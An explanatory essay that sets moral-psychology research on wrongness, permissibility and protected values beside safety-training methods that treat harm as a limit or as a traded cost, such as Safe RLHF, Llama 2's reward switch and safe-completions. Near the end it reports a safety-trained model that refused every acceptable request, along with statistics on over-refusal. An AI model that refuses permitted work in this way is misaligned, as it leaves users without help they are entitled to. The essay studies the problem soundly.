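Suppose a blizzard traps a hiker and her injured friend outside a stranger's locked cabin. She can break in or leave her friend in the snow. Breaking in is less bad, and most people would probably say she may do it. If there is an unlocked public shelter next door, breaking in is still less bad than leaving her friend to freeze, but she has no excuse for it. The ranking of the two acts is the same in both cases, but breaking in is permissible only in the first.

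A rater who compares the invented crimes (response A) with the insinuation (response B) sees only two options, like the hiker without a shelter. The assistant could also decline and suggest raising the grievance openly (response C), so it shouldn't give B, even though B is less bad than A. If a developer asks the rater whether B is acceptable, the rater could judge it against A alone or against everything the assistant could have said.

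The table shows what three simple rules would permit. It uses the same harm scores as before (+3, +1 and −2, with the safety line at 0) and adds a flat refusal scored −1.

| Rule | A and B available | A, B and C available | A, B, C and a flat refusal available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the least harmful option | B | C | C |
| Anything on the safe side of the line | Neither | C | C and the refusal |
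| Anything on the safe side, or the least harmful option if nothing is safe | B | C | C and the refusal |

All three rules forbid B when C is available, but they differ on B when there is nothing better. Philosophers disagree about that case too, and some hold that in a true moral dilemma every option is wrong, including the least bad one. A developer who has only comparisons can apply only the rule in the top row, which forbids a harmless refusal because C is slightly better.

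### Wrongness, permission, blame and punishment

In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) tested whether people use the same information to answer different moral questions. He wrote stories in eight settings. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Versions differed in whether Jenny believed the heat would burn her partner's hand, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. Each participant read one story from each setting and answered the same question about all eight, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each of four groups of 160 people answered a different question.

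The table shows how much each factor contributed to the differences in average ratings between versions of a story. The rest came from combinations of factors and from error.

| Question | What the person believed | What the person wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame is deserved? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
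| How much punishment is deserved? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

People who judged wrongness or permissibility paid little attention to whether anyone got hurt. The outcome mattered about seven times as much for judgments of blame and punishment. In a case where Jenny tried to burn her partner and failed, people reduced the blame more than the wrongness.

In another experiment, the partner always got burned, but sometimes by picking up a different piece of hot metal. Whether Jenny caused the burn accounted for 56% of the differences in blame and 36% of those in punishment, but only 6% of those in wrongness. *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026), a review, still cites Cushman's experiments as evidence that people put mental states first when they judge wrongness. It adds that people may also infer a worse state of mind from a worse outcome.

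The percentages for wrongness and permissibility are almost identical, but the two could still be different judgments. Adding one point to every permissibility rating would leave all the percentages unchanged, just as adding a constant to every harm score leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged. People could therefore weigh beliefs, desires and outcomes in the same way for both questions and still call some mildly wrong acts permissible.

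The experiment also can't show whether people treat permission as all-or-nothing. Participants rated permissibility on a seven-point scale, and the analysis used averages of at least ten people. An average of 4 could mean that everyone found the act borderline, or that half called it plainly permissible and half plainly forbidden. Cushman also didn't vary the set of alternatives, so the results don't show how people judge the lesser of two evils.

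Cushman's results give developers reason to be careful about swapping "harmful" for "wrong" in a rating task, although he didn't ask how harmful the acts were. Raters judging harm can consider what might happen if someone acted on the response, while raters judging wrongness may try to work out what the user or the assistant meant to do, which is often unclear from the text.

### How much does the exact word matter?

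Psychologists have used "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" more or less interchangeably. One experiment compared the four by having 740 people in the United States read 15 short stories, including trolley problems, lies, drunk driving, incest and messy eating. They rated their agreement with statements such as "turning the train was wrong" from 1 to 9. Each participant saw only one of the four adjectives, and half saw it with "morally" in front.

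The choice of adjective made little difference. Average agreement was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The adjective accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings, and adding "morally" accounted for less than 1%. For lying, drunk driving and keeping money from a lost wallet, the researchers found no effect of the adjective.

Ratings differed between words mainly for victimless acts that people found disgusting or taboo. Participants agreed more strongly that incest, cannibalism and sex with animals were wrong (6.17) than that they were blameworthy (5.60). Messy eating scored 4.00 for "wrong" and 3.41 for "forbidden". In each case, all the averages stayed on the same side of the scale's midpoint, so the choice of word seemed to affect how strongly people condemned an act but not whether they condemned it. This assumes that the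 midpoint separates acceptable from unacceptable, and an average can hide individuals who switched sides.

The order of the stories mattered more than the wording. People gave the trolley cases an average rating of 3.73 when they first read about diverting a train onto a side track, and 4.90 when they read that story last, after one about pushing a man in front of the train. Order accounted for about 8% of the variation in these ratings.

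A later experiment did find that "impermissible" has a distinct meaning. In it, 660 people considered dilemmas in which someone could commit a smaller wrong to prevent a greater harm. The smaller wrong was explicitly legal in one version and carried four years in prison in another. A third version didn't mention the law. Participants condemned the act most when it was illegal (an average of 4.37 out of 7), less when the law wasn't mentioned (3.90) and least when it was legal (3.35).

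The law affected people's answers to every question, including whether the act was wrong. But it had a larger effect on whether they judged the act impermissible, accounting for 3.1% of the variation, compared with at most 1.8% for the other questions. Some people probably understood "permissible" partly as "allowed by the rules". The evidence for this is modest, because the extra effect appeared when the results were analysed by participant but not by dilemma.

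The same participants were harsher when asked whether the person *should* commit the smaller wrong, or whether doing so was the *best* action, than when asked whether it was wrong or impermissible. This makes sense if several acts can be permitted but only one can be best. Yet in an earlier trolley experiment, more people said the trolley should be diverted than said diverting it was permissible. This couldn't have happened if they had used the words as philosophers do, because whatever a person should do must also be permitted.

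### Breaking a rule without doing wrong

Some psychologists think that, in trolley problems, people accept diverting the train but reject pushing someone in front of it because pushing provokes a stronger emotion. In *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, Nichols and Mallon (2006) found a similar difference in versions of the dilemmas with very little emotional force, and argued that people also apply rules.

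In Nichols and Mallon's third experiment, people distinguished between an act that breaks a moral rule and one that is wrong all things considered. Rules seem to work as thresholds, since an act either breaks one or doesn't. But Nichols and Mallon propose that overall judgments also depend on emotional responses and on costs and benefits, so someone can accept that an act breaks a rule and still think it was the right thing to do.

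When DeepMind's raters judged Sparrow one rule at a time, they decided only whether it had violated that rule. A safety label under a written policy is a similar judgment, but covers a whole list of rules.

### Does "never" mean never?

People sometimes say that an act is unacceptable whatever the benefit. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) studied values that people refuse to trade for other things, especially money. It proposed that these protected values come from absolute rules about actions, not from concern about consequences. Someone with a rule against destroying forests should find it as bad to destroy a small forest as a large one, and should get angry at having to name a price. In five experiments, such reactions were associated with refusing trade-offs. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues describe earlier work in which people were morally outraged by proposals to exchange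 sacred values for money.

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) tested how firmly people hold such values. In one experiment, 63 people judged eight acts, such as causing the extinction of a fish species. Some participants then had to think of a benefit great enough to justify four of the acts. The share of "not acceptable no matter how great the benefits" answers fell from 48% to 34% for those four acts and hardly changed for the other four.

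When challenged, participants gave up 17 of the 51 protected values they had to reconsider. In 18 cases they couldn't think of a sufficient benefit. In the remaining 16, they described a benefit that would justify the act and then said again that no benefit could. The instructions suggested that people could possibly imagine such benefits if they tried, which may have encouraged some to back down.

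In another experiment, every option had a downside. Participants imagined being the US president and having to cut government programmes, such as famine relief or protection for endangered species. They first said which cuts they considered unacceptable, and then considered pairs of programmes. When participants had judged both cuts unacceptable on their own, they called neither morally wrong in 66% of cases. We would expect someone who believes in true moral dilemmas to call both wrong, but participants did so in only 7% of cases.

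As in the hiker's situation, an act that people reject by itself often becomes permissible when the only alternative is just as bad. But participants ticked whichever statements they agreed with, so leaving "morally wrong" blank isn't quite the same as calling a cut permissible. They said that such choices can always be avoided in 23% of the conflicts between protected programmes, compared with 12% for other programmes. Perhaps some people keep an absolute rule by assuming that there will always be an acceptable alternative.

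People also compromise on protected values when the risk is small. In a third experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve genetically engineered wheat that might cause harm, ranging from a few stomach aches to the extinction of several species. The table shows how often they approved it when the benefit was certain. The last column covers cases in which the participant had a protected value, usually stated as accepting the wheat only if there was no harm.

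| Chance of harm | Approved, no protected value | Approved, protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People were also less absolute when the competing benefit was greater. They expressed protected values in 30% of cases when the wheat would bring cheaper bread and more profit for American farmers, but in 19% when it would halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries.

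People might treat a very small chance of harm as zero, which would leave their rule intact. To test this, Baron and Leshner varied the number of harms as well as the probability. People with protected values, which Baron and Leshner call "strong opinions, weakly held", were more willing to accept fewer harms than many, so their judgments did depend on quantity.

However, the steady fall in approval doesn't show that each person judges by degree. Each participant could have a sharp threshold, but if one accepts any risk below 1 in a million and another any risk below 1 in 10,000, the share who approve will fall gradually as the risk rises. The results are evidence against a threshold at zero harm, which people had claimed to have, but they don't show whether people have a threshold above zero.

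### The question can create the threshold

In *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, Bartels and Medin varied only how people stated their limits. In one story, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but kill some species downstream. Half of the 74 students first said whether they would open the dam if that would kill two species, and then gave the largest number of species they would accept losing. The other half answered five yes-or-no questions, for losses of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species.

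Students who had more protected values accepted fewer losses when asked the open question (a correlation of −0.57) but more when asked the five yes-or-no questions (+0.38). Bartels and Medin suggest that the open question makes people focus on whether to act at all, while the series makes some trade-off seem reasonable, so people focus on the overall benefit. They compare this to the owner of a family heirloom, who may refuse to sell it at any price but, once she decides to sell, may demand the best price possible out of the same respect for it.

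Accepting the loss of 18 species may not reflect careful weighing, though. Jonathan Baron pointed out that people who refuse every loss, or accept every loss, may simply prefer inaction or action regardless of the numbers. The sample was also small. Even so, the reversal is a reason to be cautious about using a forced choice to find out what people consider off limits, because a choice between A and B, like the five questions, implies that picking one of the options is reasonable.

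Bartels (2008) found that people's moral rules affected how much they approved of a harmful decision when they judged it on its own, but when they saw both options together, the total harm influenced them instead.

Protected values look less flexible in Tanner and Medin's (2004) *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*. People with strong protected values gave the same answers however the researchers framed a choice, while framing easily swayed people with few such values. The protected values in this study were also more often duties to act than prohibitions. A person who feels obliged to save a forest can care how much of it survives, which may be why protected values don't always make people ignore quantities.

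### Is there really a line?

These experiments study how people judge acts, so they can't establish whether some acts really are wrong or only worse than others. The philosopher Alastair Norcross defends *scalar consequentialism*, the view that acts are only better or worse than the alternatives. Other consequentialists also judge acts by their outcomes, but add a rule for which acts are right, such as that the right act is the one with the best outcome.

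People who hold the scalar view don't have to justify a cut-off. Suppose someone can save up to 100 lives, with each rescue requiring a little more sacrifice. If morality requires her to save at least 50, then saving 49 is wrong and saving 50 is right, even though they differ by only one life, just as 50 and 51 do. If morality requires her to save all 100, then saving 99 is wrong, as is saving nobody. A scalar consequentialist can say that each extra life makes the act better, without picking a number at which it becomes right.

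Critics object that ranking acts from better to worse doesn't show which are duties and which are merely generous. Saving a child drowning in a shallow pond is better than walking past, and giving away half one's income is better than keeping it, but most people regard only the rescue as a duty.

A scalar consequentialist can reply that blaming and punishing are themselves acts with better or worse results. A society may do well to draw a line and blame people who cross it, even if there was no line to discover. The critic will object that we blame the passer-by because he had no right to do what he did. They disagree about whether wrongness explains why we blame people or is nothing more than blame. On the scalar view, a developer who sets a safety line is choosing a useful policy, while critics think the line can be in the wrong place even if the policy works well.

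People can also accept both a threshold and degrees beyond it. *The Psychology of Moral Reasoning* gives the example of taking a paper clip from the office, stealing money from a co-worker and stabbing one's employer. Most people would probably call all three wrong, but each is worse than the one before. On this view, it makes sense to label two responses unsafe and still rank one as worse, as Safe RLHF's cost model does.

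Such an account still needs a way to rank wrong acts. It could rank them by how far they are past the threshold or by how much worse they are than the best available alternative. B has a harm score of +1, so it is only 1 past the threshold but 3 worse than C. In an emergency where the best option scores +1, an act that scores +2 is 2 past the threshold but only 1 worse than the best option. B is the worse of these two acts only when each is measured against its alternatives. Comparisons within one prompt can reveal only how much worse an act is than its alternatives.

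### Unsafe is not the same as impermissible

A rater can label a response unsafe under a written policy without deciding whether it would be wrong to give that response. The policy can prohibit some responses that the rater would find morally acceptable and allow others that the rater would find wrong.

A response can be unsafe under a policy and still permissible. BeaverTails annotators labelled the foxglove response unsafe, for example, but few people would think it wrong to tell a gardener that the plant can be toxic.

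A safe response can also be wrong to give. Suppose a parent writes that a toddler has just swallowed a handful of pills and asks what to do. "I can't help with that" counts as safe under the BeaverTails guide. But if the assistant could have told the parent to call emergency services, it has arguably failed to do something morally required. A rater will notice this omission only by thinking about what the assistant could have said instead.

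Both judgments depend on more than the text. A nurse and a user who has just written about wanting to die could both ask what dose of a painkiller is dangerous and get the same answer. BeaverTails raters see the request along with the response, so they could label one exchange safe and the other unsafe. If both users sent only the question, the raters couldn't tell the exchanges apart. They could still apply the policy to what they saw, but whether answering was permissible would depend on what the assistant had reason to believe about the person asking.

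## Is harm treated as a limit or as a cost to be traded?

A developer who has decided which responses count as unsafe still has to decide how training treats them. Training can rule out unsafe responses however useful they are, or it can accept some harm in return for enough benefit.

Philosophers disagree about the same question in human conduct. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treated rights as *side constraints*, limits on what anyone may do to another person however much good it would do. Pomona College's *Nozick on rights Notes for November 12* describe a sheriff who can save ten innocent people by executing one. If the sheriff's goal is to minimise innocent deaths, he should carry out the execution. On Nozick's view he may not, because the innocent person's right restricts what the sheriff himself does. He may save the ten by permissible means but, according to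 further notes from Pomona College, isn't required to.

Nozick treats rights as limits because, as Essential Scholars (2022) explains, people can shape their lives by a plan of their own, so nobody may use them as a means to other people's ends. Consequentialists weigh the harm to one person against the benefit to ten. A possible view between these is that a right outweighs small benefits but gives way to enormous ones. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (a 2011 chapter on Nozick's argument) criticises him for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely".

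If training treated harm as a side constraint, no amount of helpfulness and no number of safe responses to other people would make up for an unsafe response.

### When the rater makes the trade

A rater who gives one overall preference weighs harm against helpfulness without recording how. In the earlier example of the request for a rumour, the invented crimes (A), the insinuation (B) and the constructive reply (C) have helpfulness scores of 3, 2 and 1 and harm scores of +3, +1 and −2. A rater who subtracts harm from helpfulness ranks them C, B, A, and so does a rater who never chooses an unsafe response over a safe one and picks the milder of two unsafe ones.

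The two raters would disagree only if the insinuation's helpfulness were above 4, in which case the first rater would prefer it to C and the second still wouldn't. A reward model trained on their choices can't learn which rule each rater follows unless the data include such cases.

Raters may also apply standards that the developer never intended. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators at OpenAI who, when ranking responses about self-harm, favoured those that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries.

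When Dai and colleagues trained an assistant on overall preferences, it became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. The raters may often have accepted harm in return for a fuller answer. The training algorithm also differed, though, so the result doesn't show how the raters weighed harm against helpfulness.

### A fixed price for harm

With separate scores for helpfulness and harm, the developer can set the price openly. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

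$$R(x, y) - \nu\, C(x, y)$$

Here $R$ is the helpfulness score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $C$ is its harm score, or cost, and $\nu$ is the weight on harm. In the rumour example, response A has the highest total when $\nu$ is below 0.4, and response C has the highest total when $\nu$ is above 0.4.

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with seven weights for trading helpfulness against harmlessness. The lowest weights (0.01 and 0.5) and the highest (5, 10 and 100) improved one quality while worsening the other, and the moderate weights (1 and 2) also did less well than Safe RLHF.

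A very high weight resembles a limit. At a weight of 100, A would need a helpfulness score above 501 to beat C. But a weighted sum applies the same weight to differences between safe responses, so it can't be strict about unsafe responses and lenient about safe ones. Suppose one safe response has a cost of −2 and a helpfulness of 10, and another has a cost of −3 and a helpfulness of 1. The totals are 210 and 301, so the nearly useless response scores higher. Under a limit at zero, both responses are allowed and the more helpful one is preferred.

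Mu and colleagues also used a sum, but fitted its weights to a written policy. A language model judged whether statements about a response were true, such as "contains a short apology" or "expresses judgment of the user". The total reward was the helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of these judgments. The researchers chose weights that ranked sample responses in the order the policy required, with a gap of at least one point where possible. For a request the assistant should refuse, a polite refusal ranked above a judgmental one, and both ranked above compliance. Training therefore turned each of the policy's rules into a number of points, which a high enough helpfulness score could outweigh.

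### Llama 2's switch

Meta's method for Llama 2 uses either the safety score or the helpfulness score for each response, and never adds them. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R_s$ is the safety reward model's score, and $R_h$ is the helpfulness reward model's score. Meta tagged prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. It then rescaled the chosen score and subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

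On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.10 has a reward of 0.10 however helpful it is. In this respect, the switch works like a side constraint. But it doesn't guarantee that a safe response gets the higher reward. If the only safe alternative has a helpfulness score of 0.05, the unsafe response does.

The bigger weakness is where the cut-off lies. On Meta's safety test set, 45% of unsafe responses scored above the 0.15 cut-off. If the prompt isn't tagged, such a response is scored on helpfulness alone. Tagging should catch many of these cases, but it also removes any reward for helpfulness, so the assistant has no reason to answer a harmless question well if it was tagged for sounding dangerous.

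### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues began with a limit that Nozick might recognise:

$$C(x, y) \leq 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y$$

An assistant can write an enormous number of responses to each prompt, and reinforcement learning offers no easy way to guarantee that all of them are safe. Dai and colleagues therefore replaced this limit with one on the average:

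$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x, y)\big] + d \leq 0$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and responses, and the developer chooses the number $d$ to set how strict the limit is.

Suppose an assistant writes ten responses, nine with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +6. The average is

$$\frac{9 \times (-2) + 6}{10} = -1.2$$

The assistant meets the limit when $d$ is zero, even though one response in ten is unsafe. Setting $d$ to 2 would rule it out, but it could meet the limit again without changing the unsafe response. Lowering the cost of each of the nine safe responses to −3 would bring the average to −2.1.

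The ten responses can go to ten different users, so a harmless answer about soup for one user can help offset a smear of somebody's colleague written for another. A side constraint forbids this kind of trade.

Very safe responses also seem to get too much credit. Under the cost model's assumptions, 12% of raters would call a response with a cost of −2 unsafe, compared with about 0.005% at −10. Lowering the cost from −2 to −10 therefore changes few raters' verdicts, but it offsets 8 points of harm elsewhere.

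To enforce the limit, Safe RLHF trains the assistant to increase

$$J_R - \lambda J_C$$

where $J_R$ is the average helpfulness score, $J_C$ is the average cost plus $d$, and $\lambda$ is the adjustable weight on harm, which is never negative. At any given moment, then, Safe RLHF is using a weighted sum. It differs from the fixed version in that the price of harm changes until the assistant stays within an overall budget.

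Three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45%. Direct comparisons by human evaluators imply that people would prefer the final assistant to Alpaca about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The assistant was already safe enough in the third round, and training then mostly made it more helpful while keeping harm low.

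This fall can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because the cost models, reward models and prompts also changed between rounds. Still, the result shows that a limit on the average can leave few unsafe responses, though such a limit doesn't guarantee this.

### Stopping safe answers from paying for unsafe ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation". Their remedy is to replace every negative cost with zero before taking the average:

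$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x, y),\, 0)\big]$$

This average is zero only if no response is unsafe. The table applies both averages to three imaginary assistants that write ten responses each.

| Costs of the ten responses | Ordinary average | Average with negative costs set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at −2, one at +6 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| Nine at −10, one at +6 | −8.4 | 0.6 |
| All ten at −1 | −1.0 | 0 |

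The assistant whose responses are all safe looks the worst of the three by the ordinary average, but it is the only one that meets the limit when negative costs are set to zero.

Peng and colleagues reward a safe response for helpfulness alone. For an unsafe response, they subtract its cost multiplied by a penalty weight, which rises as long as unsafe responses keep appearing and never falls. In theory the weight can rise without limit, so no gain in helpfulness could justify an unsafe response. In practice they cap the weight to keep training under control, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can still outweigh the penalty.

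They tested the idea on a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the average cost didn't make the model safer, but their method reduced the number of unsafe responses.

They also compared complete training runs from two starting models. Safe RLHF's first cost model scored responses to one set of prompts, and GPT-4 judged responses to a partly different set.

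| Model and training | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, rectified | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

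The fifth row shows compensation in a real model. Its average cost is far below zero, yet the same cost model classifies 23% of its responses as unsafe. The rectified version did better in every column and also scored higher on helpfulness than Safe RLHF.

The cost model's percentages probably make every method look safer than it is, because the same model supplied the training signal. In GPT-4's more independent evaluation, more than a quarter of the rectified assistants' responses were still unsafe. Replacing the average with a stricter formula doesn't correct the cost model's failures to detect harm.

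### A fixed penalty that still works on average

*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, by Pandit and colleagues, uses a similar formula with one important difference. It averages the costs first and only then replaces a negative result with zero:

$$J_R - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x, y)] - d,\; 0\big)$$

In this formula, $d$ is the highest average cost allowed, and $\lambda$ is fixed. If $d$ is zero, the penalty for the nine responses at −2 and one at +6 is zero. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective "enforces safety in expectation (not per-sample)". They argue that a limit on each response would be brittle because training would depend on the single worst violation.

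Their cost model reduces how much very safe responses can offset unsafe ones, because its scores are probabilities and can't fall below 0. The average score is then the predicted share of unsafe responses, which is easier to interpret than an average of −1.2. But a limit of 0.1 would still allow about one blatantly unsafe response in ten.

The "certifiable" in the title refers to a theorem about how far the best possible solution can exceed the limit. That solution exceeds the limit only if it gains more helpfulness than it loses to the penalty. If helpfulness scores lie between 0 and 10 and $\lambda$ is 100, exceeding the limit by more than 0.1 would bring a penalty of over 10 points, more than the assistant could gain. The theorem covers only the best possible solution, and only harm as the cost model measures it. In their experiments, the researchers chose a moderate $\lambda$ by trial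 and did not calculate the value the theorem requires.

On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, the assistant trained with the new penalty and cost model gave 106 safe responses, and Safe RLHF's gave 22. The new cost model also scored the responses, which favours the assistant trained to satisfy it. When people compared the two assistants, the new one had a smaller advantage on harmlessness and was preferred on helpfulness in 54.4% of cases, with ties counted as half a win. Both tests combine the new penalty with the new cost model, so they don't show how much each contributed.

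### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI took another approach for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply a safety score $s$ by a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response that fully follows the safety policy scores 1 for safety, a severe or definite violation scores 0, and a minor or borderline violation scores in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safe alternative or a well-explained refusal. The table gives plausible scores for the rumour request.

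| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented crimes | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B: insinuation | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| C: declines and suggests talking | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

No amount of helpfulness can raise A's reward above zero. B's violation is only borderline, so its helpfulness can still outweigh the harm. B scores lower than C but much higher than the flat refusal. The product therefore treats severe harm much like a limit and minor harm as something helpfulness can outweigh.

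A reward of zero doesn't quite prohibit even severe harm. A safe response with no value to the user also gets zero, so the formula doesn't rank it above a severe violation. Training also raises the average reward, so it can favor answers that risk severe harm. Suppose detailed answers to a certain kind of question are perfectly helpful and safe 90% of the time, and severe violations the other 10%. Their average reward is 0.9. If cautious answers are always safe but score only 0.7 for helpfulness, training favors the detailed ones.

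The product also depends on absolute safety scores, so harm comparisons alone wouldn't be enough to train this way.

OpenAI had previously trained its models to follow a strict rule of complying or refusing based on the request, but this did not strictly limit harmful output. Its earlier model o3, for example, fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting a firework compound at a distance, but refused a slightly more suspicious version that asked for the same information. GPT-5 answered the neutral version with general guidance and withheld the operational details.

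To test the new method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five people rated the safety of each model's response on its own and chose the more helpful of the two.

| Model | Rated safe | Chosen as more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusals | 87% | 30% |
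| Controlled test, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusals) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

Clearly unsafe responses fell by a third in the controlled test, which is consistent with a reward that penalizes severe violations most. Failures were also milder in automated tests. On biological risks, an AI grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3.

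GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways, so the controlled pair of models is better evidence. But OpenAI changed both the example answers and the reward between those two models. The experiment is evidence that the two changes together work better than refusal training, but it doesn't show that multiplying the scores works better than using a weighted sum or a constraint.

### The case for trading

A limit on harm by itself gives an assistant no reason to help. Nozick's sheriff violates no constraint by doing nothing, and neither does an assistant that refuses every request. The other part of the objective has to provide that reason, and a stricter limit excludes more useful responses along with the harmful ones.

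Mu and colleagues' first model trained on human safety data refused every acceptable request in the evaluation and achieved a "perfect" safety score. The comparisons contained too few cases in which a needless refusal lost. After fixing the data, they compared the resulting model with their rule-based sum and with a model trained only to be helpful. Members of the team judged the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

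| Training | Responses not unsafe | Acceptable requests not refused | Combined F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based sum | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based sum was 2.7 percentage points less safe but answered 12.3 points more of the acceptable requests. Many developers would accept that trade-off, especially if the extra unsafe responses were mild. Neither safety method imposed a strict limit in training, so the table shows that near-perfect safety can mean answering fewer acceptable requests, but not that strict limits cause this. SafeDPO comes closer to testing that because it aims at a strict limit, and it refused more safe requests than Safe RLHF did.

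The F1 score in the last column is itself a way of trading harm against helpfulness. It ranks the model trained only for helpfulness above the one that gave no unsafe responses. Somebody who regards unsafe responses as forbidden would reverse that order, however much the safer model refused. A developer can therefore train each model under a limit and still make this trade when choosing between the finished models.

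Uncertainty is another reason to trade harm against usefulness. Almost any useful answer about medicine or computer security has some chance of helping someone do harm, so a limit of zero risk would forbid nearly all of them. Even people with protected values, who say they would never accept a particular harm, often accept a small enough chance of it. A workable limit has to allow some risk, and the developer can hardly decide how much without considering what users would lose.

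Someone who treats harm as a limit can accept weighing risk against usefulness in borderline cases and still object to offsetting a harmful answer with harmless ones. Allowing a small risk in a useful answer about painkillers is a judgment about that answer. Harmless recipes given to other users don't justify an obvious smear, and neither does the aim of avoiding needless refusals.

### Enforcing a line

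Treating harm as a limit requires a threshold between safe and unsafe responses, which comparisons alone can't provide. Even when a developer sets a threshold, training doesn't automatically enforce it. Safe RLHF sets a threshold of zero but applies it to an average across responses. Rectified Policy Optimization applies it to each response, but caps the penalty. In standard RLHF, even the ideal assistant has some chance of writing any response that its starting model could write, unless the reward for that response is minus infinity. SafeDPO's theory assigns that reward to unsafe responses, but the trained assistant still gave some.

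A developer can enforce the limit more directly after training, by checking each response before the user sees it. Dai and colleagues recommend adding such checks, and Pandit and colleagues developed a version that generates several responses and selects among them. Because each response is checked on its own, safe responses can't offset a harmful one. A harmful response can still get through if the cost model gives it too low a score, and the check will block useful answers if the limit is too strict.
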